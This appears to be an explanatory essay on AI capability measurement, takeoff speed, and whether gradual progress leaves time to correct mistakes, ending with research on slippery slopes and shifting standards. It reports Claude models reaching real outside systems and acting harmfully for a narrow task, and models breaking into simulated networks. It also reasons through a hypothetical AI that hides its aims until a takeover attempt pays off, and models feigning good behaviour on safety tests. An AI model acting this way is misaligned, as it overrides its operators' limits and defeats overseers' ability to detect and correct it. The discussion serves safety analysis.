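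Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) took the scoring explanation much further in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, the jump became a steady improvement. With more test questions, even the strict score showed that the smaller models were doing better than chance. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing. They also produced "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks by scoring them harshly, though they did not conclude that real jumps were impossible.

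Later work found that some jumps remain when the metric changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) compared models by how well they predict text instead of by size. On several tests, performance stayed at the level of guessing until prediction reached a certain quality and then rose sharply, even under smooth scoring.

*Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao et al., 2025) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. Zhao and colleagues trained the same small models many times from different random starting points. On some tasks, some copies learned the skill and others failed to, with few in between. Larger models were more likely to learn the skill, and that likelihood rose gradually with size. A company that trains one large model of each size would therefore see a sudden jump. The jump would be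 real for that model, even though the likelihood of learning the skill had risen smoothly. This seems the most helpful result in the dispute, although experiments on small models may not carry over to the largest ones.

A logarithmic scale can also make growth look more gradual than it is. The evaluation group METR measures AI agents by their "time horizon", the length of the tasks they complete half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. In its April 2026 report *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, the research organisation Epoch AI takes the logarithm of this figure to put progress on a roughly straight line. This is a sensible way to look for a change of pace, but each equal step up the line multiplies the task length by the same factor, and a reader who sees only the line could easily expect each step to add the same number of hours.

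### When partial success doesn't count

The right kind of score depends on its purpose. A smooth measure is usually better for predicting the next model's abilities, because it shows progress before the first success. To assess what the current model can do to the world, the measure should match the harm. It should give partial credit when a nearly correct output is nearly as useful, as with a translation that has one wrong word, but not when any error means failure, as with a password.

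A test by the UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that examines advanced models, shows why it helps to count both steps and finished attacks. The institute built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, called "The Last Ones". Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and the newer Claude Mythos Preview completed 22, a solid but unremarkable improvement. But Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 3 of its 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

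The finished attacks matter more to a network's owner if the valuable data sits behind the last step. But an intruder who gets through 22 steps may already have read the company's email, so even a break-in is only partly all-or-nothing. The institute's step counts also provided a warning that the finished attacks could not, because a model that regularly gets halfway is much more worrying than one that never gets past the first step, even though both fail.

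### A steady index and a hacking test

Results from late 2026 show that a smooth measure and a harsh one can differ widely. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many tests into one number. Its units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI calculates that the best score rose by about 6 points a year until the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, and has since risen by 14 points a year in a nearly straight line.

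OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra about eight weeks later. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, scores them at 162 and 166. GPT-6 Astra's score was very close to the trend, which implied about 165 for a record-setting model at that date, with a likely range of 162 to 171. On a rival index, reported in Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the two models tie at 61 for general intelligence.

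The same two models had opposite results on Zero Energy, the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke in without human help on every completed run (11 and 12 runs respectively). Unlike The Last Ones, this network had strong security controls and no weakness that the institute had planted for an attacker to find.

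Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and that its chief executive had expected it to hold out much longer. GPT-6 Astra's median attack took 42.6 hours and cost $429 in computing. GPT-6.2 Astra needed 15.4 hours and $168.

The conditions favoured the attacker in several ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the institute switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and that the network had automated defences but no security team watching it. A set-up error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended, as if they already had a foothold inside, though they had no login details. But the models had no internet access. The network was also smaller than most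 companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so there were fewer ways in but also less to search.

These conditions are good reasons not to conclude that GPT-6 Astra could break into any real company. They do less to explain why Astra succeeded and GPT-5.6 Sol failed, because Sol had the same advantages. The institute acknowledges that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. A model that runs out of budget before completing an attack gets the same score as one that could never complete it.

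A rough calculation suggests that a tiny improvement per step can't explain the contrast, even if the task was long. Eleven successes in eleven attempts are reasonably compatible with a true success rate as low as 76 percent. If Sol had 12 attempts, its failures are compatible with a rate as high as 22 percent. On a task with ten or more equally difficult steps, going from 22 to 76 percent means making less than a fifth as many mistakes per step. A long task can still exaggerate the effect of an improvement that size.

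Other hacking tests had similar results. The security company Irregular compared the two models on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success rates rose from 14 to 63 percent on easy challenges, from 15 to 30 percent on medium ones and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top category. So GPT-6 Astra had become much better at hacking in general, but a broad index that averages hacking-related skills with everything else barely reflected the improvement.

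The Astra models may also have gained an ability that the network happened to require. Thesis9 reports that both formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen before in its simulated networks. If Sol could not do one essential step, it could not finish, however reliable it was at the rest. It is unclear from the published results how much of the difference came from a new ability and how much from fewer mistakes.

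Either way, the steady rise in the index would have been a bad guide to this danger. In August, someone could have correctly predicted that the next model would score about four points higher, but wrongly concluded that it would be about as good at breaking into networks as the last one. A network that kept out one model but not the next is a safeguard that stopped working, so the risk is new in kind under the definition used here, at least for networks that nobody is actively defending.

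The index could mislead an alarmed reader just as easily. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do. None met Epoch AI's standard for employees, not even GPT-6.2 Astra, which had broken into Zero Energy in all 12 attempts.

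## Whether gradual progress leaves time to correct mistakes

Some people expect AI to become extremely powerful and still feel fairly relaxed, because they expect to see trouble coming. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI improves continuously, meaning without large jumps relative to the earlier trend.
2. So before anyone builds a dangerous system, they will build slightly weaker ones with the same faults.
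3. People will see those faults and fix them.
4. Therefore no catastrophe will come without warning.

This extrapolation argument doesn't need the tolerance premise. Its defenders can admit that some small step turns a harmless system into a dangerous one, as long as the fault is already visible in the system just before that step. But seeing the fault doesn't guarantee time to correct it, just as a town can get a flood warning only ten minutes before the water arrives. The argument is reassuring only if the warning comes early enough and people act on it.

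### Continuous, slow and predictable

Premise 1 is about the size of the jumps, not how quickly they happen. Suppose a fault becomes visible when AI reaches a certain level of ability, and people can no longer contain it at eight times that level, which is three doublings later. If ability doubles once a year, engineers have three years to find a remedy. If it doubles every four months, progress is just as continuous, but they have only one year, and a remedy that takes 18 months comes too late.

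The pace can also change. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, told a British parliamentary committee that METR had found the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks at "around twice the rate" of March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration, with substantial uncertainty, to the use of AI in the research. In the example, doubling the pace would halve the time for repairs. If the first doubling took a year and each later one took half as long as the one before, three doublings would take 21 months and all the rest would fit into the next three months. That curve has no jumps, though no real process could follow it for long.

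*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025) points out that in the board game Go, AI went from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest within a year. The programs may have passed through every level of professional skill on the way, but nobody had long to study one that played like a good professional.

A continuous path can also be hard to predict. Someone who steps left or right on each toss of a coin never moves more than one pace at a time, yet nobody can tell in advance where they will be after a thousand tosses. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 before its deployment, the results were consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance, but METR could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities even with its hardest tasks.

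Premise 1 is a forecast, and writers who are alarmed about AI make it as often as those who aren't. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) predicts that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, just as GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, and that AI will at some point overtake people. Steady improvement doesn't guarantee that AI will overtake people, since the sequence 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, ... rises forever without reaching 1. Alexander expects progress to level off eventually, but sees no reason why the ceiling should be just below human ability. Anyone who believes in such a ceiling therefore has to explain what would cause it.

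### The debate over takeoff speeds

Researchers call the passage from AI with modest effects to AI that transforms the world "takeoff". "Takeoff Speeds", a February 2018 essay by Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, defines takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19 percent a year, compared with roughly 3 percent today, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be faster than any past growth in the world economy. AI Impacts, a research group, found that since about 3000 BC world output had never doubled in one period without first doubling over a period four times as long, though figures for ancient economies are largely guesswork.

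Christiano argued that before anyone has an incredibly powerful AI, somebody will have a slightly worse one, which will already change the world a great deal. Replying in 2021, Yudkowsky agreed that the slightly worse AI would come first. He wrote that a nuclear pile that almost sustained a chain reaction did come before the first one that succeeded, by about an hour. But he denied that a system with nearly all of a later one's technology must have nearly all of its effects. Chimpanzees share most of the human brain's design but have had far less than a tenth of the human effect on the planet.

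Christiano had already answered the point about chimpanzees by arguing that evolution did not select them for usefulness, whereas AI companies work hard to make every model useful, and that a quality designers pursue directly tends to improve smoothly. This is persuasive for abilities that companies compete on, such as writing code. But Christiano also observed that features nobody is optimising often change rapidly. No company is trying to make its models good at hiding their aims, so his argument gives little assurance that this ability would grow gradually.

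World output may also be the wrong thing to measure. Businesses take years to adopt a new technology, so a very powerful AI could exist before output had doubled. The takeoff would then count as fast even though the models had improved steadily. Tom Davidson avoided this problem in a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, by estimating how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. He expected this to take about three years.

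The AI researcher Jan Kulveit thinks many disagreements about AI safety come down to whether people expect true cliffs or just steep slopes. On a slope there are systems partway up, including some that try to deceive people and are bad at it. Researchers can study those systems, test remedies on them and perhaps use them to help make their successors safe. Kulveit doesn't think continuity solves the problem, because people could succeed with each system and still end up powerless.

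Altman is more optimistic in his 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", although he too lists making AI safe as a problem that people still have to solve. He writes that the singularity happens bit by bit, and that exponential progress looks vertical ahead and flat behind but is one smooth curve. This is accurate but not very reassuring, because an exponential curve looks like that from every point on it, including a point just before a disaster.

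### Whether weaker systems show the same faults

A weaker system may have a fault without showing it. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that can hide 95 percent of what it is doing. People would probably catch it misbehaving, so it has a reason to behave well that an AI able to hide everything does not have.

Suppose that a system with harmful aims would lose nine times as much from a failed attempt to seize control as it would gain from a successful one. An attempt is then worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 90 percent. A slight increase in the system's ability that raises this chance from 89 to 91 percent would make an attempt its best course of action, and the people watching it would have seen only good behaviour until then.

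This system estimates its chances of success perfectly, which no real system does. One that overestimates its chances will try too early and fail, giving the warning that the reassuring argument relies on. Premise 2 is therefore most plausible for clumsy or rash systems, and less plausible for systems that are good at judging what they can get away with. It is also plausible for faults that don't involve scheming. For instance, a habit of ignoring restrictions to finish a task should appear in both weak and strong systems, because it doesn't depend on waiting for the right moment.

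### Whether people fix the faults they see

The incidents of 2026 tested Premise 3. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' real computer systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed the fourth, from January, which staff discovered only about seven months later, in August, while gathering transcripts for METR. A much wider search of some 481 million transcripts then found nothing else as serious.

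Noticing a fault doesn't guarantee that it gets fixed, either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes that summer's incidents to poor operational security and to its models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had already described both tendencies in the system cards it publishes with new models. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) adds that the company had failed to notice an eleven-month gap in one of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse.

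People can disagree about whether a warning has occurred. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research. Outsiders can't easily settle the matter. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

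Still, warnings evidently change what companies do. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that after the incidents, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing down reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, to improve safety. But Premise 3 requires fixes to keep pace with the models, and two behaviors that persisted after system cards described them suggest that so far they have not.

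### Checkpoints for intervention

A related argument, which doesn't depend on weaker systems, is that people will face a series of decisions before any AI could destroy them and can refuse at each one. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) pieces it together from remarks by well-known people. Pinker responded to the idea of an all-powerful, malevolent computer by saying not to build one. Blake Richards and co-authors argued that a superintelligence would depend on people for energy and chips, and would want to preserve humanity much as people want to preserve the plants that make oxygen. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, asked whether people wouldn't notice an AI exterminating them and turn the computers off. He has since said that AI poses an existential risk, mainly through malicious use.

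The argument, slightly condensed, is:

1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after people had passed several checkpoints.
2. These include building it, giving up control of the resources it needs, automating the whole economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction and losing the ability to shut it down.
3. At each checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.
4. Therefore people can prevent the catastrophe.

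Swoboda and colleagues agree that people will face such choices, but doubt that most of them would help. Once a superintelligence existed, it could make money on financial markets, manipulate people, hack into weapons systems and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to switch it off. They see more promise only in the decision whether to build it. For that to work, people would have to recognise a dangerous system in advance and agree not to build it, but no leading company joined the six-month pause that an open letter proposed in 2023.

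Much of the case against the later checkpoints follows from the definition of a superintelligence. It is better than people at planning and persuasion, so it gets around the obstacles in its way. If progress is gradual, people will first meet systems that are brilliant at some things but still need human help with others, and the later checkpoints could work for those systems.

Having several checkpoints gives less protection when the same cause can carry a company past all of them. If people had an even chance of stopping the danger at each of five checkpoints, and the chances were independent, they would stop it 97 percent of the time. But the commercial rivalry that pushes a company past one checkpoint will also push it past the next. If rivalry alone decided what happened at all five, the chance of stopping the danger would be only 50 percent. A law could weaken the rivalry by binding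 every competitor at once. White writes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed legislation that includes a limit on how fast AI systems can improve themselves.

### Before and after

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that people can learn from their mistakes with AI only up to a point. An AI that turns against humanity before that point is too weak to kill everyone, so people survive and can study the failure, but a later one would succeed. Engineers therefore have to get the first AI past that point right without having tested their methods on one that powerful. The book compares this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground as much as they like but cannot bring back for repairs.

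This argument requires a threshold of power but doesn't require a jump in ability. A non-swimmer who keeps walking down the floor of a pool will end up out of their depth, even if the slope is too gentle to notice. The threshold also depends on what people let the system do, so a model might be below it inside a sealed network and above it when running a robot factory.

A jump would make matters worse, because the first system past the threshold would be very different from anything people had tested. In a review of the book, the philosopher William MacAskill thought sudden large leaps unlikely and expected slower progress to let people learn from weaker systems and use them for safety research. One could also argue that if no sharp line divides "before" from "after", the outcome cannot depend entirely on a single first attempt.

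That last point is weaker than it sounds. Suppose people build ten generations of AI, each with some chance of turning against them. If the line between survivable and fatal revolts is sharp, a revolt is never fatal in the first five generations and always fatal in the last five. If the line is blurred, the chance that a revolt is fatal rises steadily from 5 percent in the first generation to 95 percent in the tenth. The table shows the chance that humanity survives all ten generations in each case.

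| Chance of a revolt | Sharp line | Blurred line |
|---|---|---|
| 10% in every generation | 59% | 60% |
| 10% at first, then halving each generation | 99.4% | 97% |

Blurring the line makes almost no difference if people learn nothing, and makes things slightly worse if they learn a lot, because it gives the early, badly understood systems some chance of being fatal. How much people learn from one generation of systems to the next matters most in this example, so the critics need to show that lessons carry over.

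In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations in which an AI could succeed in going rogue, which developers can't safely experiment with. His plan is to make an AI follow instructions on safe inputs, check that it isn't pretending, and then study how its behaviour carries over to new situations until there is good reason to expect it to follow instructions on dangerous inputs too. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith (2025) also argues, against Yudkowsky and Soares, that even an AI with quite alien motivations could follow instructions where it matters.

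Gradual progress helps this plan because the last safe situations will closely resemble the first dangerous ones. However small the steps are, the AI could get away with misbehaving in a dangerous situation but not in a safe one. That difference doesn't matter to an AI with no hidden aims, so tests in safe situations are a fair guide to how it will behave. But an AI waiting for its chance to misbehave would care about little else, so the plan relies heavily on checking whether the AI is pretending.

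### A safe record that depends on weakness

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rated the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models (those with aims their developers didn't intend) as low. Anthropic based this partly on extrapolation, arguing that experience with its earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the newer ones. It lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

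Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and relied entirely on the company's document.

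Such a record extrapolates poorly because it doesn't show whether a model is unlikely to attempt something disastrous or unlikely to succeed if it does. The risk of catastrophe can be treated as the chance of an attempt multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. A model with a 50 percent chance of trying and a 0.1 percent chance of succeeding poses a risk of 0.05 percent, and so does a model with a 0.1 percent chance of trying and a 50 percent chance of succeeding. Both would probably have a spotless record. But if the first model became as capable as the second without any change in its aims, its risk would rise to 25 percent, five hundred times what it was.

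METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) relied on experience with previous models and on limited capabilities to conclude that risk was low. When METR (2026) reviewed Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for several weeks without major incidents. Those weeks are sensible evidence about Opus 4.6, but a more capable successor will have no such record when it is released. Anthropic raised its own rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" between its first and second risk reports, as one would expect if much of the safety had come from models' limited capabilities.

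None of this, including METR's verdict, shows that the models are misaligned. They might behave well at any level of power. A weak system is less dangerous than a strong one, but AI companies are working hard to make their systems stronger, which would remove that protection.

### How much good behaviour proves

In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recorded a discussion between Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind, researchers who interpret the behaviour of today's systems differently. According to his summary, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), they agreed on more than he had expected. Their main disagreement was over a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems keep speeding up AI research on a fixed stock of computers, so that perhaps ten years of progress takes six months. Erdil put the chance of this within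 three years at 10 to 20 percent and Kokotajlo at over 50 percent. Both thought the world needed a serious plan, and even Erdil's estimate means a substantial chance of having very little time to correct mistakes.

They also disagreed about how AIs would treat people if they greatly outnumbered and outthought them, and about how much it matters that current AIs mostly seem "pretty nice". There is a decent case that it matters, because companies train each generation with methods similar to the last, so good behaviour now is some evidence that the methods work. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, thinks most current models are pretty well aligned, and would probably prefer what Claude 3 Opus would want on full reflection to what a median human would (evhub 2025, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*). Yet he remains very worried about future models, partly because people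 will find it harder to check the work of systems smarter than themselves. Cotra raises a doubt about current models too, since it is hard to tell whether training has made them safe or just taught them to do well on safety tests.

Good behaviour is strong evidence of good intentions only if a badly intentioned system would have behaved differently. Suppose someone thinks a model has a 50 percent chance of being well-intentioned, and that a well-intentioned model would pass a long series of tests 99 percent of the time. If a badly intentioned model would pass only 20 percent of the time because it is too clumsy to pretend, a pass should raise the person's confidence to 83 percent. If a badly intentioned model is skilled enough to pass 95 percent of the time, a pass should raise that confidence only to 51 percent.

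So good behaviour in weak models is good evidence about those models, but tests on stronger models bear more directly on the danger. Passing these tests proves less, though, because stronger models are better at pretending to behave well. Tools that examine a model's internal activity, like those in the rhyme study, could help if pretence leaves traces researchers can recognise.

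## Slippery slopes and standards that shift

Gradual progress gives people time to correct mistakes, but that time helps only if they still want to correct them. Slippery slope arguments give a reason to doubt that they will. In these arguments, taking one step changes something, such as the law, the difficulty of going further or people's sense of what is normal, and that change makes a worse step more likely.

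A sorites argument, unlike a slippery slope argument, doesn't claim that one step will cause the next. Suppose a town is thinking of raising a speed limit from 30 to 31 miles per hour. "If 31 is safe, so is 32, and so on up to 90" is a sorites, and it fails as the heap argument does. "If we raise the limit now, drivers will keep asking for more, and in ten years it will be 40" is a slippery slope argument. It may be wrong about the drivers, but it doesn't need the tolerance premise, so explaining exactly why 40 is dangerous doesn't answer it.

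### How one decision leads to another

Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, defines a slippery slope as any situation in which decision A, which you might like, materially raises the probability that others will bring about decision B, which you oppose. This definition is broader than Walton's, which requires that stopping become impossible at some point. Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman, in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, also require only that the later step become more likely.

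Volokh, a law professor, takes the example of gun registration, which some American gun owners fear will lead to confiscation. It could do so in at least six ways:

- Police with a register know which houses to search, so confiscation becomes cheaper.
- The register may give police legal grounds for searches that courts would otherwise forbid.
- People may start to see owning a gun as a privilege that the government grants.
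- Each new rule may seem too minor to be worth a fight.
- Winning one vote may help supporters of gun control to win the next.
- If registration is a nuisance, fewer people will buy guns, which leaves fewer voters with a reason to oppose confiscation.

Volokh finds only two of the routes at all plausible in this case, and both depend on the register being useful to the police. The list is helpful because each route needs its own evidence and has its own remedy. For example, a law that barred police from using the register for searches would do nothing about changes in attitudes.

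None of these routes requires anyone to confuse registration with confiscation. Volokh stresses that a slope can exist even when a clear and principled line separates A from B, because the slope depends on whether other voters, judges and legislators will draw the line there.

People who want the last step on a slippery slope sometimes say so. *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*, Volokh's post on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who favoured a total gun ban. Krauthammer called a ban on assault weapons "purely symbolic" and thought its only real justification was to "desensitize the public". Volokh concludes that it can be reasonable to be suspicious of a small proposal because of who is making it, though textbooks usually treat that as a fallacy.

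### Ten likely steps

The probabilities of the steps in a slippery slope multiply, as they do in a long task. If a slope has ten steps, and each has a 90 percent chance of happening once the one before it has happened, the chance of reaching the bottom is only about 35 percent.

Reaching the bottom of a slippery slope is much more likely if an early step removes the obstacles to the rest. If the first of ten steps has a 90 percent chance and each of the other nine then has a 99 percent chance, the chance of reaching the bottom is 82 percent. So to make a slippery slope argument convincing, a person should spend less effort describing the whole descent and more identifying the step after which stopping becomes hard.

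Even a high chance of reaching the bottom is not enough to justify refusing the first step, because the same thing might happen anyway. Refusing A makes sense if

[P(B given A) − P(B given not A)] × harm of B > benefit of A.

Suppose B is fifty times as bad as A is good. The slippery slope is then a good reason to refuse A only if A raises the probability of B by more than two percentage points. An increase from 34 to 35 percent is too small, while an increase from 0.1 to 3 percent is large enough, even though B is far less likely overall in the second case.

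The difference can also be negative. A modest reform sometimes satisfies people who would otherwise have pushed for a drastic one, and opponents of the drastic reform should then welcome the modest one.

### Whether people can tell good slopes from bad

The philosopher David Enoch made a slippery slope argument against using slippery slope arguments in *Once You Start Using Slippery Slope Arguments* (2001). Such arguments rely on people being bad at sticking to certain distinctions, such as the one between voluntary and involuntary euthanasia. But if so, people will probably also be bad at sticking to the distinction between good and bad slippery slope arguments. Anyone who uses the good ones will end up using the bad ones too, so it would be better to use none.

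The psychologists Adam Corner and Ulrike Hahn replied that people can tell the difference. Part of their evidence is an experiment in *The Slippery Slope Argument* (Corner, Hahn and Oaksford, 2006), in which 60 students each rated four such arguments from 0 to 10. The researchers varied how likely the predicted outcome was and how bad it was. In one version of a story about euthanasia, for instance, doctors warned that clear guidelines would be hard to write. Ratings were highest when the outcome was both likely and very bad, and lowest when it was neither, much as the formula above suggests. *The Bayesian Approach to Informal Argumentation* (Corner, 2008) cites this and later experiments against Enoch.

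This shows that people can distinguish good slippery slope arguments from bad ones, at least to some extent. But the researchers had told the students which outcomes were likely, whereas in politics people have to work that out for themselves, often while someone is trying to frighten them.

Later experiments give more support to Enoch. Anderson et al. (2025) ran 15 studies of who finds slippery slope arguments convincing, with participants from the United States, the Netherlands, Finland and Chile. Most of the arguments were textbook examples about everyday life, such as a single cookie leading to a ruined diet. In one study, 500 Americans read either a full chain of events or the same chain with the middle step removed. Those who read the full chain rated it more logical.

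This is odd in terms of probability, because breaking a diet by way of ten cookies tomorrow can't be more likely than breaking it in any way at all. The participants may not have made a mistake, since the middle step offers an explanation and they were judging logic, not likelihood. Still, the result suggests that adding detail can make a slippery slope more persuasive while making it less probable.

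The main finding was that conservatives rated the arguments as more logical than liberals did. The average correlation across the surveys was 0.24, which accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation between people. People with extreme views did not differ consistently from moderates. In another study, with 501 participants, the researchers told some people to think carefully and made them wait ten seconds before answering. Their ratings averaged 4.0 on a nine-point scale, compared with 4.5 for the rest. The drop was larger among conservatives than among liberals, but that difference could have been due to chance.

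Anderson et al. deliberately avoided political topics in these arguments, and they suggest that strong partisans on either side may favour slopes that support their own views. Either way, the ideology of the person making a slippery slope argument is not evidence about whether the slope exists.

### How a standard moves

A slippery slope can be real because each decision changes the standard for the next. Corner and colleagues tested this with an invented story in which the Finnish government protects areas with unusually many species of large animals. It had rejected sites with 114 and 149 species and accepted sites with 224 and 259. Thirty students then had to decide whether to protect a site with 179. Half were told that the government had also accepted a site with 218 species, and none of these 15 would protect the new site. The other 15 were told that the extra site had 194 species,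 and 11 of them would protect the new one.

Another 30 students rated the argument that accepting the extra site would lead the government to accept the one with 179 species. They found it more convincing when the extra site had 194 species (an average of 4.0 out of 10, against 2.6), which was also when the slope turned out to be more slippery.

The students' decisions fit a simple rule in which the boundary lies halfway between the rejected site with the most species and the accepted site with the fewest. If the government has accepted a site with 218, the boundary is 183.5 and the site with 179 fails. If it has accepted one with 194, the boundary is 171.5 and the site with 179 passes. Accepting that site lowers the boundary to 164, which lets in a site with 165, and so on. Under this rule, though, lenient decisions alone can't lower a standard past a clear refusal. The boundary here can't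 fall below 149 unless someone overturns the rejection of the site with 149 species.

Corner found the same pattern without numbers. In an experiment, 52 students rated arguments about which crimes an invented island should punish with at least 20 years in prison. The argument that a lighter sentence for one crime would lead to a lighter sentence for assault with a gun averaged 5.0 when the first crime was assault with a knife, but only 2.7 when it was assault without a weapon. *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument* (Corner, Hahn and Oaksford, 2011) reports that the more confident people were that two cases belonged together, the stronger they tended to find the argument.

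The philosopher Anneli Jefferson points out in the survey *Slippery Slope Arguments* that similarity is harder to judge in moral questions than in counts of animals. Some opponents of same-sex marriage predicted that it would lead to marriage between people and animals. The two kinds of marriage may have looked similar to these opponents, but their prediction depended on whether everyone else saw the similarity too.

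Jefferson also repeats an example from the philosophers Nelson Goodman and Bernard Williams. The forger Han van Meegeren sold increasingly bad imitations of Vermeer, and experts accepted them because they compared each new painting with a set of "Vermeers" that included his earlier fakes. Once the experts removed the fakes from the set, they could see how bad the later ones were.

Safety standards can shift in a similar way. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described what she called the normalisation of deviance at NASA. Hot gas was not supposed to damage the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets. When engineers found damage after an early flight, they analysed it, decided there was enough margin and flew again. Each safe return seemed to confirm their judgement, and they came to treat damage that had once surprised them as normal. In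 January 1986, on an unusually cold morning, a seal failed and the shuttle Challenger broke apart, killing all seven people on board. Vaughan found that the managers had mostly followed the rules, so the disaster did not require anyone to behave recklessly.

Generalising from Challenger requires care, because people study it because it ended in disaster. Organisations that relax an overcautious standard and turn out to be right rarely attract an inquiry. A useful test would be whether anyone can explain why the relaxed standard is safe without relying on the fact that nothing has gone wrong yet. AI companies face this test whenever a new model shows a fault that its predecessor also had.

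### When bad cases become rare

Standards can also become stricter without anyone noticing. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari and colleagues (2018) showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. For some participants, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50 to 6 percent. These participants started to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. Warning people about the change, or paying them to be consistent, did not prevent the effect. People showed the same effect when judging whether faces were threatening and whether research proposals were unethical. When blue dots became more common, people's idea of blue narrowed.

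A team that reviews AI transcripts could make both mistakes. If models improve, the reviewers may start to count milder failures as serious and report that nothing has changed. If serious failures become common, they may stop counting some of them. The team can check for this by mixing old transcripts in with the new ones and seeing whether reviewers still grade them as they did before. The Vermeer experts in effect did this when they took the fakes out of the comparison.

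### Frogs and frozen lakes

The best-known image of gradual danger is the frog that jumps out of hot water but stays in cold water and dies as the water is slowly heated. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes (Reposted)* retells the story as a parable that libertarians use about lost freedoms, and Volokh admits in a note that he had not checked it. In 1869 the physiologist Friedrich Goltz found that a healthy frog tried to escape as the water warmed, and that only a frog whose brain he had removed stayed put. Some later experimenters reported that very slow heating could fool a healthy frog, but modern biologists say that frogs get out if they can.

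People do sometimes fail to notice gradual change, though, and the way data is presented affects whether they notice. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), Liu and colleagues showed people a chart of either a town's winter temperatures or whether a local lake had frozen each year. Both charts reflected equally strong warming trends. Across experiments with 799 people, those who saw the lake chart thought climate change had affected the town more. The difference was moderate (0.4 standard deviations), so the average person in the lake group gave a higher rating than about 66 percent of the temperature group.

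In follow-up experiments, the researchers asked 398 people whether the pattern shifted at some point. *Informing the Boiling Frog* reports that people who saw yes-or-no data were more likely to see such a shift and agreed more about where it occurred, although the underlying change was gradual. The researchers call this an "illusion" of sudden shifts.

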